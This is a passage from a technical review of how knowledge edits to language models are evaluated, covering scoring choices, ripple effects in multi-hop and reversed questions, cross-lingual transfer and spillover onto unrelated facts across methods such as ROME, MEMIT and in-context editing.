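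The average is low partly because GRACE and WISE, two methods that store edits in added memory, scored only 1.2% and 21.6%. A form of fine-tuning reached 61.1%, ROME 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%. Scores on zsRE and CounterFact also dropped sharply, so the new questions were not the main cause of the fall.

To separate the causes, Yang and colleagues varied how they scored Llama-3-8B's answers to 3,000 QAEdit questions. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

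| Scoring | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 |
| Prompt begins "Please answer the question" | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 |
| Model continues from its own tokens | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini judges the answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 |

Yang and colleagues emphasize teacher forcing, but removing it lowered ROME's score by only 7.9 points, while letting the model decide when to stop lowered it by 22.7. The two problems are related, because teacher forcing also fixes the length of the answer.

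Models often gave the right answer but then repeated it or drifted off topic. One wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Another correctly named Mary Kom as a member of the Indian parliament's upper house, then went on to discuss her boxing career. Under the judge's instructions, a repeated answer is incorrect. This is reasonable for measuring whether the output is usable, but a model that repeats the right name has in some sense taken up the edit. The 38.5% figure therefore probably understates how often the edits changed the model's answer.

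Even easy paraphrases lowered the scores further. Across all the methods and models, success on QAEdit under free generation was 38.9% for the original questions and 35.1% for reworded ones. ROME, one of the better methods, fell from 69.1% to 57.0% on Llama-3-8B.

All these results are for single edits, each made to a fresh copy of the model. Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits one after another. Average success under free generation fell to 9.3%. Fine-tuning did best, at 40.5%, while ROME and MEMIT scored 0.2% or less on every model. Even under teacher forcing, ROME and MEMIT reached at most 11.4%, so scoring was not the main problem. The models also lost most of their ability to answer unrelated questions.

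Larger batches helped MEMIT, which did best when it made all 1,000 edits at once, but no method reached 30% with batches of more than one edit. In a smaller run with five batches of 20 edits, MEMIT's first batch worked well initially but got worse as MEMIT made later batches. Later edits were also less successful from the start.

Liu and colleagues found that MEMIT edits still had an efficacy of 98.2% after 2,000 edits, which seems to conflict with these results. But they edited 100 facts at a time and modified MEMIT to protect earlier edits, as AlphaEdit does. A model can evidently still answer direct questions about the edited facts after many edits if the method protects the earlier ones, though the negation and true-or-false results come from the same models that Liu and colleagues edited.

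### How the choice of metric changes the ranking

The scoring rule can also determine which method appears best. Pohl and colleagues compared MEMIT with in-context edits, which state the new fact in the prompt, and with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only small added matrices. They made 16 edits at a time to GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, using 2,048 examples from each of four datasets.

On CounterFact with GPT-J, MEMIT scored highest under the dataset's usual test, which compares probabilities, with 86.6% against 79.4% for in-context edits. When the test was whether the expected answer appeared in 20 tokens of generated text, in-context edits led by 51.1% to 46.2%. MEMIT scored lowest when the test was whether each token of the answer was the model's top prediction. The ROME and MEMIT papers used probability comparisons, so their results may have favoured these methods over simply telling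 the model the new fact in the prompt.

Without any edit, GPT-J scored 61.4% on CounterFact under the usual rule, partly because some of the questions have answers that should not change. On RippleEdits, the unedited model scored 54.3% under free generation, slightly higher than it scored after any of the edits.

Searching generated text for the right answer can produce false matches. In one example, the expected answer to where the Italian statesman Alcide De Gasperi worked was Rome. The model wrote that he had worked in the Italian parliament, but the scorer counted the response as a success because it later said he was born in Rome. Pohl and colleagues checked 200 examples by hand and found that false matches became more common when answers were longer than about 30 tokens. A language model with 32 billion weights agreed with the human ratings slightly more often than exact matching did.

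### Longer texts, challenges and written reasoning

After an edit changes a location, a model may name the new location in its first sentence and the old one in its third. Short answers would not reveal this, so *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024) proposed rating whole passages. Raters look for evidence of the edit, errors about facts that should have stayed the same, and contradictions within or between passages. They also rate whether the text stays on topic and reads naturally.

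An edit must also withstand disagreement in conversation. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) uses two prompts from earlier work that cast doubt on the new answer. In the milder one, the speaker says that the answer contradicts what they know and asks for another. The stronger one restates the old fact, adds an apology as though the model had already conceded, and repeats the question. A model might also abandon a true, well-learned fact under such pressure, so a fair comparison would test unedited facts the same way.

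*Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that edited opinions, too, held up less well when a user challenged them. It extends the test to a three-turn conversation in which the user asks about the opinion, contradicts the answer and then rephrases the challenge. A model can also contradict itself when the user has not challenged it. Li and colleagues count this as a failure only if the answer asserts the new fact, then denies it and never returns to it, and they use a language model to detect such answers.

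*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) tested edits on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before answering. Methods that change the weights did worse on it than on general-purpose models. The edited model could produce the right next token, but its reasoning often led it back to the old fact.

Conventional tests that look only at the final answer miss this failure. *CRANE* (2026), which studies reasoning models that handle images as well as text, also checks whether the reasoning uses the new fact. *EtCon* (2025) adapts the free-generation test of Yang and colleagues by asking models to reason step by step and judging the complete output.

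### Other languages

Translation changes the subject's name as well as the words around it, so it is a harder test of an edit than most paraphrases. In 2024, Qin and colleagues found that edits transferred weakly between Chinese and English in the bilingual model Baichuan. Recent tests have found the same in other models.

Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026), in *CLM-Bench*, wrote 1,010 false edits in Chinese, then translated them into English, to avoid the awkward phrasing and unfamiliar subjects of datasets translated from English. After they used MEMIT to make 1,000 Chinese edits at once to Llama-3-8B, the model scored 63.2% in Chinese and 19.6% in English. After 1,000 English edits, it scored 75.5% in English and 44.4% in Chinese.

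The second pair of figures probably doesn't show partial transfer. The study gives no scores for the unedited model, and its scoring gives credit for each matching token. Another method, PMET, scored about 20% in English and 42% to 43% in Chinese, whether Hu and colleagues made the edits in English or Chinese. This suggests that PMET's edits hardly worked, and that a model can reach such scores without a successful edit. If so, MEMIT's edits barely transferred between the languages in either direction.

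Edits transfer better between closely related languages. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, edited Llama-3.1-8B in English and tested it in four other languages. AlphaEdit scored 97.0% on CounterFact in English and 89.6% in German, but only 58.7% in Hindi, 57.9% in Chinese and 54.1% in Urdu. These scores compare the probabilities of two answers, so random guessing would score about 50%.

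The ROME formula helps to explain the difference. Let k₁ be the key vector for the subject in English and k₂ the key vector for the same subject in another language. The edit changes the layer's output for k₁ by r₁ = v∗ − Wk₁. For k₂, it changes the output by αr₁, where

α = (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₂) / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁)

At layer 20, α was 0.21 for German, 0.09 for Chinese, 0.03 for Hindi and 0.02 for Urdu. A Hindi prompt therefore received about 3% of the change that the English prompt received.

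Verma and colleagues then trained the model to represent the same subject more similarly across languages. This raised α for Hindi to 0.62, but ROME's score in Hindi rose only from 49.6% to 50.2%, and in German it fell from 72.6% to 61.2%. ROME scored only 50.8% in English, so these figures are a poor measure of how well a successful edit transfers. But the researchers also calculated the change each language would need for its own edit, and most of it pointed in a different direction from the English change, so strengthening the English change cannot supply what is missing. They warn that a safety-related edit might likewise work in one language and fail in another, although they tested only factual edits.

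## Does an edited model draw the consequences?

Reworded and translated questions are still about the edited fact, but a ripple effect concerns a different fact, which the edit never mentions and the model has to infer from the edited one. In tests from 2023, edited models seldom made this inference. In an October 2026 experiment with ordinary chat questions, they often did, at least when the question named the edited subject and the model was allowed to write out its answer.

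### Six criteria and one new sibling

Cohen and colleagues sort the test questions in RippleEdits by six criteria, which they illustrate with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Criterion | Example question | Correct answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? | Prince |
| Compositionality I | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Now includes Carminowe's profession |
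| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Now includes Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Now includes Carminowe |
| Preservation | Which sibling does Prince have besides Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson, as before |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before |

Logical generalization covers whatever follows from a relation's rules. These rules include the symmetry of siblinghood and the transitivity of location, by which a building in Rome is also in the country that contains Rome.

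Both kinds of compositionality involve two-hop questions, which require chaining two facts, but the edited fact comes first in one kind and second in the other. To give the professions of Prince's siblings, a model starts from the edited fact and adds what it already knows about Carminowe's profession. The question about Paisley Park Records doesn't mention Prince, so the model has to work out that he founded the label before it can use the edited fact.

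The overall score also includes preservation and relation specificity, which test for spillover. A model can pass both tests by changing nothing, which is probably one reason the unedited GPT-J slightly outscored its edited versions in the comparison by Pohl and colleagues.

### How edited models scored on RippleEdits

The benchmark has 2,000 edits based on recent changes to Wikidata, 1,000 false edits to randomly chosen subjects, and 1,000 false edits to popular subjects. Each edit comes with an average of about 19 to 27 questions, depending on the group. The model writes up to 20 tokens, and its answer counts as correct if the expected name appears anywhere in them.

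Cohen and colleagues counted an edit only if the model then gave the new answer to the direct question. They counted a test question only if the model had answered it correctly before the edit. Otherwise, a model could fail because it had never known what Carminowe did for a living. With GPT-2 XL, an average of 853 of the 2,000 recent edits qualified, as did only 29% of the test questions. The scores are fairly generous to the editing methods because they leave out every edit that failed outright.

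Even so, the methods that change weights scored badly on several criteria, which their overall averages of 38% to 66% hide. For popular subjects, MEMIT on GPT-2 averaged 49.6%, with 100% on both aliases and preservation but 45.2% on compositionality I, 21.2% on compositionality II and 6.7% on logical generalization. Every method scored at least 86.8% on alias questions with every model. These questions are about the same fact under another name, so they are closer to paraphrases than to consequences.

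The table gives the percentage scores on GPT-2 for four of the criteria, averaged over the recent, random and popular edits.

| Criterion | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 26.5 | 29.0 | 39.1 |
| Compositionality I | 37.9 | 35.3 | 17.0 |
| Compositionality II | 37.7 | 39.1 | 13.6 |
| Relation specificity | 37.6 | 39.1 | 34.4 |

MEND did better than the locate-then-edit methods on logical rules but much worse on two-hop questions, so no method was best at spreading edits in general. The subject's popularity also mattered. On GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% on logical generalization for random subjects but 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is because many more facts depend on the changed fact when the subject is popular.

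These models were small by today's standards, and ROME's average score rose with size, from a GPT-2 with 345 million weights to GPT-NeoX with 20 billion. But the problem persists in newer models. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, used MEMIT to make 100 of the popular edits, one at a time, to Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Llama-3 scored 19% on logical generalization, 45% on compositionality I and 0% on compositionality II. Qwen2.5 scored 6% on logical generalization and 39% on compositionality I. Llama-3's scores are rough because only 44 of its edits succeeded, but they are no better than GPT-2's in 2023.

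### Stating the fact in the prompt, and kinds of error

Cohen and colleagues also tried an in-context edit, which put "Imagine that" and the new fact before the question. This simple method did best overall, beating ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 points on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA.

When the recent edits were made in context, GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, scored 100% on compositionality I but 33.3% on logical generalization. The researchers read 100 of its answers to logical questions and found that it declined to answer 49, with phrases such as "unknown" or "a mystery". The much smaller LLaMA declined 28. GPT-3's low score therefore reflects refusals to answer as well as failed inference.

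They also sorted 200 failures of each method on each of three models. With ROME on LLaMA, the model gave the old answer in 20.5% of failures, declined to answer in 45%, and gave a wrong name or unrelated text in 34.5%. With in-context edits, it gave the old answer in 11%, declined to answer in 71%, and gave a wrong name or unrelated text in 18%. ROME on GPT-2 produced wrong names or unrelated text more often than on LLaMA, in 42% of failures.

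Cohen and colleagues conclude that when a ripple effect fails, the model has usually changed its answer wrongly rather than kept the old one, since at least 68% of failures in every setting were something other than the old answer. They count "unknown" as a wrong change, which seems harsh, because a person told that Prince had a brother called Nicholas Carminowe might also hesitate to say more about the family. Wrong names are more worrying because they mean an edit can remove a correct answer without supplying the new one.

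### Longer chains of facts

RippleEdits tests at most two hops. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, built questions from chains of two to four facts and edited one or more facts in each chain. One question asks for the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. The original chain runs from WALL-E to Andrew Stanton to Pixar to Emeryville. One edit makes James Watt the creator of WALL-E, and another moves the University of Glasgow, Watt's employer, to Beijing, so the correct answer becomes Beijing.

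The researchers kept only chains in which GPT-J could recall every unedited fact. ChatGPT wrote three versions of each question, and GPT-J got credit if it answered any of them correctly. Before any edit, it answered 40.5% of the questions correctly. It gave the new correct answer to 7.4% after ROME edits and 7.0% after MEMIT edits, although it could recall 88.3% and 96.2% of the edited facts, respectively, when asked about them directly. A second set of 1,868 questions tested true edits, which reflected real changes such as a new British prime minister. After ROME edits, the model always answered the direct question correctly, but it answered only 0.3% of the multi-hop questions correctly.

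Zhong and colleagues inferred that editing hard-codes an answer without integrating the fact into the model's knowledge. They also tested whether difficulty with the reasoning could explain the failures, by giving the model worked examples that state each fact in the chain before the final answer (chain-of-thought prompting). The table shows GPT-J's scores on the false edits with these prompts, by the number of facts in the chain.

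| Method | 2 facts | 3 facts | 4 facts | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit (original answers) | 39.5 | 31.1 | 52.4 | 39.5 |
| ROME | 37.3 | 10.0 | 7.7 | 19.9 |
| MEND | 11.3 | 13.4 | 9.6 | 11.7 |
| MEMIT | 23.3 | 4.7 | 5.1 | 11.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 2.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |

When prompted to write the steps down, a model from 2021 could already use a ROME edit in a two-step argument about as well as it used other facts. The edited model scored 37.3% on chains of two facts, almost as high as the unedited model did with the original facts. Zhong and colleagues describe the prompts as a slight help and the results as still a catastrophic failure, which is fair for the longer chains but not for this result.

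The sharp drop for three and four facts is harder to interpret. Length alone does not make the questions harder, because the unedited model did best on the longest chains. But longer chains also tend to contain more edits, all of which have to work. Chains of two facts had at most two edits, while about three quarters of the chains of four facts had three or four. ROME scored 23.7% with one edit, 26.5% with two, 8.2% with three and 5.0% with four. The published figures do not separate the effect of more edits from that of more steps.

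*DeepEdit* found that some edits in MQuAKE conflict with each other. These conflicts do not affect the scores above, which come from editing one case at a time, and Zhong and colleagues corrected their standard sample in September 2024. A model can also reach the right final answer through wrong intermediate steps, so *PokeMQA* (2023) proposed a stricter measure, hop-wise accuracy, which counts an answer only if every intermediate step is also correct.

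Newer models have not raised the scores for weight edits on MQuAKE. *EchoEdit* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reported that MEMIT and AlphaEdit each scored about 7% on the benchmark's false edits, with both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. On RippleEdits they scored between 8% and 17%, far below the 2023 averages. The paper does not describe excluding failed edits or questions that the model could not answer before the edit, which may account for much of that difference.

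### Reversed relations and inherited properties

The ROME paper had already reported that its edits work in only one direction. Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024) measured this on a larger scale in *TAXI*, which tests edits to categories. One edit makes the Siamese, a cat breed, a kind of dog. The forward question is what kind of thing a Siamese is, and the reversed question is which of several animals is a kind of dog.

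On Llama-2 with 7 billion weights, ROME's edits succeeded on 78% of the forward questions and 10% of the reversed ones. Fine-tuning's success rate fell from 98% to 5%. Powell and colleagues expected this, because both the model and the edit work from left to right. A ROME edit acts at the subject's name, so it can have no effect until "Siamese" appears in the text, and in the reversed question "Siamese" is the answer the model has to produce.

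In-context edits scored 100% on the reversed questions, better than people did on the forward ones. Powell and colleagues doubt that this shows reasoning, because the prompt contains the word "Siamese", which makes a language model more likely to produce it again, whatever the question. They suspect that reversed questions in RippleEdits inflated the scores of in-context edits there too. That inflation would not explain the whole lead, since in-context edits also did well on two-hop questions about facts that the prompt does not contain. On LLaMA, for example, they scored 74.8% on compositionality I for the recent edits, against 47.8% for ROME.

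TAXI mainly tests inheritance. For example, if an edit changes a Siamese from a cat to a dog, the model should predict that it barks. The test set has 976 edits to 164 subjects, and each edit mentions only the new category. The model then chooses among several properties, such as barking, chirping, meowing and mooing. Consistency is the share of correct answers for properties that should change, and invariance is the share for properties that both categories have in common, such as fur.

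| | No edit | Fine-tuning | ROME | In-context edit | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New category accepted | 3% | 98% | 78% | 100% | not tested |
| Consistency | 14% | 23% | 43% | 47% | 86% |
| Invariance | 78% | 73% | 76% | 91% | 91% |

Random guessing would give a consistency of roughly 25%, so ROME did transfer some properties that were not stated in the edit. Fine-tuning transferred none, despite its near-perfect score on the category itself. Part of ROME's shortfall comes from failed edits, which TAXI does not exclude. Failed edits cannot explain the shortfall of in-context editing, which always changed the category but still reached a consistency of only 47%.

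The comparison with people probably exaggerates the gap. The 19 participants read instructions explaining that an animal inherits the properties of its imagined category, so that a parrot that is a fish, for example, has scales. The models received no such explanation, and without it, someone told that a Siamese is a dog might reasonably picture an unusual dog that meows.

### Methods built to spread an edit

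Most attempts to improve these scores leave the model's weights unchanged and guide it through the chain. Zhong and colleagues proposed one such method, MeLLo, which stores the edited facts in a separate list, has the model split the question into smaller ones, and checks each tentative answer against the most relevant fact on the list. With one case edited at a time, MeLLo raised GPT-J's score on the false edits to 38.9%, close to the unedited model's score on the original questions.

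*RippleCOT* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) instead extended the "Imagine that" prompt with five worked examples, each consisting of a new fact, a question, the reasoning and an answer. This raised GPT-J to 81.7% on MQuAKE and Vicuna, another model with 7 billion weights, to 87.3%. However, the worked examples came from MQuAKE by default, so they may have taught the models the form of that test. On RippleEdits, Vicuna reached 89.8%, but GPT-J scored 47.5%, slightly below the 48.4% it scored with ROME. With the plain "Imagine that" prompt, GPT-J scored only 26.1%. The advantage of in-context edits evidently depends on the model's ability to follow the prompt.

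Another approach is to work out an edit's consequences first. ChainEdit, a 2025 method by Dong and colleagues, uses logical rules to carry an edit along a chain of related facts. Shi and colleagues drew on its rule extraction for EchoEdit, which collects the facts surrounding an edit from a database and the model's own memory, then has a language model write a rule for updating them. For example, if an edit moves Barack Obama's birthplace from Kenya to Hawaii, the rule also changes his recorded nationality to American. A smaller model, trained on the output of a stronger one, breaks each question into steps and looks up the answers. On the false edits in MQuAKE, EchoEdit scored 68.6% with Llama-3.1-8B, but only 32.8% without the collected facts. Most of the improvement therefore comes from outside the edited weights. EchoEdit answers questions about changed facts better, but this doesn't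 show that the model itself has revised its beliefs.

Longer chains remain difficult even with such help. *Model Editing with Graph-Based External Memory* (2025) introduced HYPE, which with GPT-J scored 46.7% on chains of two facts, 39.7% on chains of three and 23.1% on chains of four.

### Ordinary questions in a chat

The strongest evidence that plain weight edits can spread to related facts comes from Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*. They argue that researchers had been testing edits in ways that kept the model from reasoning. Many tests present an unfinished sentence, such as one about the position a man's father held, and check whether the answer comes next. The model has to combine two facts internally, who the father is and what position he held, before it writes a word. Chatbot users instead ask questions, and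 the chatbot usually replies in several sentences.

Ye and colleagues made single false edits with four established methods, then asked the edited models multi-hop questions in their normal chat format, without instructing them to reason step by step. One edit changed the origin of the musician Spike Hughes from London to Philadelphia. They then asked which famous food people associate with the city he comes from, and the expected answer was cheesesteaks.

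Another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, gave each reply a factuality score from 0 to 5. A reply scored 5 if it clearly used the new fact to reach its conclusion, and 0 if it relied on the old fact, rejected the new one or was empty. The table shows the average scores, converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | No edit | Fine-tuning | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 8.4 | 33.0 | 25.2 | 49.6 | 47.4 |
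| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 17.8 | 9.6 | 55.0 | 52.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.0 | 16.6 | 21.6 | 64.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.4 | 49.6 | 43.0 | 65.8 | 60.8 |

ROME on Qwen3.5-9B had the highest average score, 65.8, compared with 6.4 without an edit. The model received full marks for 56.7% of its answers and zero for 24.2%, so it usually either carried the edit through to the end or did not use it. In one reply that scored zero, a model edited with MEMIT first stated the new fact, then retracted it and answered from the old one. Earlier tests of small reasoning models found the same kind of reversal.

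The judge's scores seem reasonably reliable. People who rated 100 of the replies by the same rules gave an average of 3.17 out of 5, compared with the judge's 3.21, and their scores had a correlation of 0.88 with the judge's. The replies also read naturally. ROME-edited Qwen3.5-9B scored 90.2 for fluency, down from 98.4 before the edit, so it mostly avoided the repetition that Yang and colleagues had found when edited models wrote freely.

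### Why writing out the steps helps

Ye and colleagues treat each relation as a function from one thing to another. Let f give a person's city of origin and g give the food associated with a city. The answer to the question about Hughes is then

g(f(Spike Hughes))

The edit changes f so that f(Spike Hughes) = Philadelphia. The model already encodes g(Philadelphia) = cheesesteaks, and it learned to combine facts during training. So the edit does not have to contain the answer about food, as long as it supplies the city when the model computes that answer.

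An edited model can draw a consequence much more easily if it first writes out the intermediate fact. Suppose its reply begins by stating that Spike Hughes comes from Philadelphia. The edit is most likely to work here, because this is almost the sentence used to make it. The model then reads "Philadelphia" in its own text as it continues, and only has to answer an ordinary question about Philadelphia. It can't write the intermediate fact first if it has to complete a sentence in which the food comes next.

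Ye and colleagues used a language model to classify the correct answers Qwen3.5-9B gave before and after ROME edits. Qwen3.5-9B stated the intermediate fact first in 75% of these answers before editing and 81.3% afterwards. In the rest, it gave the final answer alone or explained it afterwards, so writing the steps first is common but not necessary for a correct answer.

This explanation also fits the MQuAKE results from 2023, in which ROME did almost as well as the unedited model on chains of two facts once GPT-J wrote out the steps. Ye and colleagues also argue that the benefit grows with the model's general ability, but their four models are too few to establish a trend. Scores for ROME and MEMIT rise from the weakest model to the strongest, while scores for fine-tuning and MEND fall before they rise, and even the model with half a billion weights reached 49.6 with ROME.

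The experiment also doesn't show how much of the improvement is due to the chat format. For the same questions, Ye and colleagues compared the probability of the edited object, "Philadelphia", with that of the correct answer, "cheesesteaks". After ROME edits to Qwen3.5-9B, the edited object was more probable in 30.2% of cases, up from 5.5%. These figures can't be compared with the chat scores because they measure how often the edited object outranks the correct answer, not how often the model would have completed the sentence correctly.

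Comparing different studies does not settle the question either, because their tests differ. With MEMIT on Llama-3.1-8B, Shi and colleagues reported 7.1% on MQuAKE, while Ye and colleagues reported 52.0 out of 100 on their chat questions. MQuAKE questions involve chains of up to four facts, often with several edits. The chat questions depended on a single edit, and the judge gave partial credit.

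### Questions that do not name the subject

The questions in the chat experiment name the edited subject, so the first step in answering them is to recall the edited fact. RippleEdits calls this compositionality I, and Park and Jo found it the easier kind of two-hop question for Llama-3. Ye and colleagues did not use their chat format for questions like the one about the founder of Paisley Park Records, where the model has to work out the edited subject itself.

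Written steps might help there too. If the model first writes that Prince founded the label, his name is in the text and the edit can take effect. MQuAKE offers some indirect support. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) counts 240 of MQuAKE's two-hop, single-edit questions in which the edited fact comes first and 359 in which it comes second. ROME's 37.3% on two-hop questions with written steps covers both positions, so the edits probably didn't fail every time they came second. A direct test on current models would be more convincing.

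Inherited properties are a promising case for the same reason. TAXI scored the probabilities of fixed answers, so the model could not write that a Siamese is a dog and that dogs bark. Reversed relations are less promising, because a model asked about Nicholas Carminowe's siblings could list every fact it has stored about him without mentioning Prince, and a ROME edit has no effect until Prince's name appears.

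## What does a single edit disturb that it should leave alone?

Because a ROME edit takes effect wherever the subject's name appears, it can also disrupt answers to questions that contain the name but ask about something else. Suppose an edit changes the founder of Microsoft to Steve Jobs. The model should still correctly answer when Microsoft was founded (another fact about the same subject), who founded Amazon (the same relation for another subject), and where Mount Etna is (a fact with no apparent link to the edit).

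Spillover can reach all of these facts, but the specificity questions that Meng and colleagues wrote for CounterFact cover only subjects other than the edited one. An edit could therefore make the model answer every other question about Gazi University incorrectly and still get a perfect specificity score, as long as the model continued to place AnadoluJet in Ankara.

### Other facts about the same subject

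To test for this, *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) introduced EVOKE, a benchmark of 1,489 false edits. Many of its questions have correct answers unrelated to the edited object, so it is easy to see when the edit has wrongly affected an answer. For example, after an edit changes Spike Hughes's place of origin to Philadelphia, the model must complete "The profession of Spike Hughes is" and "Max Mosley originates from", where the correct answers are still "musician" and "London".

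In GPT-J, ROME raised the average probability of the edited object from 0.6% to 54.2% on questions about other relations of the same subject, but only from 0.3% to 2.5% on questions about other subjects. Zhang and colleagues call this editing overfit and suspect it arises because editing methods concentrate on the link between one prompt and one answer.

Ye and colleagues ran the same tests on newer models in 2026, again with one edit at a time. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the edited object was more probable than the right answer.

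| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: same subject | Llama-3.1-8B: other subjects | Mistral-7B: same subject | Mistral-7B: other subjects | Qwen3.5-9B: same subject | Qwen3.5-9B: other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2 | 10 | 2 | 16 | 6 | 14 |
| Fine-tuning | 88 | 92 | 100 | 98 | 92 | 93 |
| MEND | 26 | 60 | 24 | 50 | 51 | 84 |
| ROME | 57 | 16 | 51 | 19 | 67 | 18 |
| MEMIT | 73 | 18 | 70 | 21 | 75 | 19 |

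After MEMIT edits, models chose the edited object over the correct answer in 70% to 75% of questions about the same subject and 18% to 21% of questions about other subjects. MEMIT raised the error rate by 68 to 71 percentage points for the same subject but only 5 to 8 points for other subjects, where the unedited models already made most of the errors. MEND did more damage to facts about other subjects, and fine-tuning damaged both groups of facts almost completely.

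The pattern for ROME and MEMIT is unsurprising given their design. The key vector represents the subject but not the relation, so the edited layer returns much the same target vector for any question about that subject. Ye and colleagues point out that such an edit could mean either "change this one fact" or "give the new answer whenever this name appears".

Some of the damage seems avoidable. Zhang and colleagues proposed an addition to these methods called LTI (Learn the Inference). It compares the edited model with an unedited one that has the new fact in its prompt, and penalizes differences in how the two represent the subject and in what they predict next. With ROME on GPT-J, this reduced the edited object's average probability on same-subject questions from 54.2% to 10.2%. But the right answer was more probable than the edited object in only 28% of cases, down from 80% before any edit.

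Ye and colleagues then found a simpler remedy. MEMIT normally searches for its target vector in large steps, which push the vector to an abnormal length, and limiting the length only partly corrects this. On Llama-3.1-8B, reducing the step size from 0.5 to 0.01 and allowing more steps gave better results than LTI on every measure. AlphaEdit and several other methods use the same large steps, so this setting may also cause part of their spillover.

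All these tests use plain text and compare the probabilities of two answers. The chat experiment by Ye and colleagues included only multi-hop questions. It is therefore unclear how often an edited chatbot would tell a user that Hughes worked as a "Philadelphia" rather than recover and give a sensible reply.

### When the edited subject has just come up

The good results for other subjects also depend on leaving the edited subject out of the prompt. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) put the edited statement before each CounterFact specificity question. For example, the model reads that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English, then has to complete "The native language of Montesquieu is". The table shows how often the model gave the right answer (here "French") a higher probability than the edited object ("English").

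| Method | GPT-2 XL: question alone | GPT-2 XL: after the edited statement | GPT-J: question alone | GPT-J: after the edited statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 78% | 52% | 83% | 63% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit | 71% | 38% | 79% | 54% |
| ROME | 76% | 14% | 79% | 33% |
| MEMIT | 77% | 32% | 82% | 40% |

The unedited models also did worse with the extra sentence, perhaps because language models tend to repeat what they have just read, so a fair comparison gives the edited and unedited models the same text. On GPT-J, ROME scored 4 points below the unedited model with the question alone and 30 points below it when the edited statement came first. For MEMIT the gap grew from 1 point to 23, and for fine-tuning with a limit from 4 points to 9.

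Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues call these edits "loud facts". In one example they moved the Louvre to Rome in a small version of GPT-2. Once the text mentioned the Louvre, the model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". The edit also made related words such as "Vatican" more likely, which CounterFact's comparison of two answers cannot detect. They therefore added a measure that covers every possible next word w:

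Σ P(w) log( P(w) / P∗(w) )

P is the unedited model's probability for the word and P∗ is the edited model's, so the sum is zero if the edit changes nothing. On GPT-J, adding the edited statement multiplied this measure by about 5 for ROME and 11 for MEMIT, but by less than 2 for fine-tuning with a limit.

This looks like another form of the same-subject problem. The edit changes the vector at the subject's name, and attention lets every later token draw on that vector, even in a sentence about someone else. In a real conversation about the Louvre, its name would come up repeatedly.

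The size of the effect varies between models. In a similar test from EVOKE, Ye and colleagues found that MEMIT edits to Llama-3.1-8B raised the share of cases in which the edited object was more probable than the right answer from 31% to 72%. On Qwen3.5-9B, the share rose only from 36% to 46%.

### Models trained on invented facts

Nobody has a complete list of what a language model knows, so tests like these can check only a sample of the facts an edit might damage. Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on invented facts. These facts covered 200 entities and 50 relations, each with five interchangeable names. Every fact was a sequence of three tokens: subject, relation and object.

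Takahashi and colleagues built two versions of this world. In one, any two entities were equally likely to be linked. In the other, a few entities had many links and most had few, which is closer to real knowledge. The models used the GPT-2 design, with 6, 12 or 24 layers. Trained on a fifth of the possible sequences, they answered about 99% of all possible sequences correctly. The researchers then used ROME to link a subject to a new object.

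After an edit, the models still gave the right answer for at least 99% of facts that shared the edited relation, but for only 17% to 57% of the other facts about the edited subject. The experiment probably exaggerates this contrast because the subject always comes first in its sequences. The subject's vector at the edited layer is therefore the same whatever the relation, and the edit fully affects every question that uses the same name. In English, the relation can come before the name, as in "The profession of Spike Hughes", which can alter the key vector a little.

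Edits to well-connected subjects did the most damage. The correlation between a subject's number of links and the model's loss of accuracy was between 0.82 and 0.94 in the more realistic world, and about 0.3 in the other. Some of this is probably because a subject with more facts has more that can be damaged. Either way, editing a fact about a famous person puts more knowledge at risk than editing one about an obscure person. In five of the six models, damage also tended to increase with the size of the change to the subject's vector.

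Takahashi and colleagues then found that edits damaged facts about the subject whose relations the model represented as more similar to the edited relation. This held in all six models. In a 6-layer model, for example, the average similarity was 0.59 for damaged facts and 0.49 for undamaged ones. So changing someone's birthplace should be more likely to damage what the model knows about their place of residence than about their profession.

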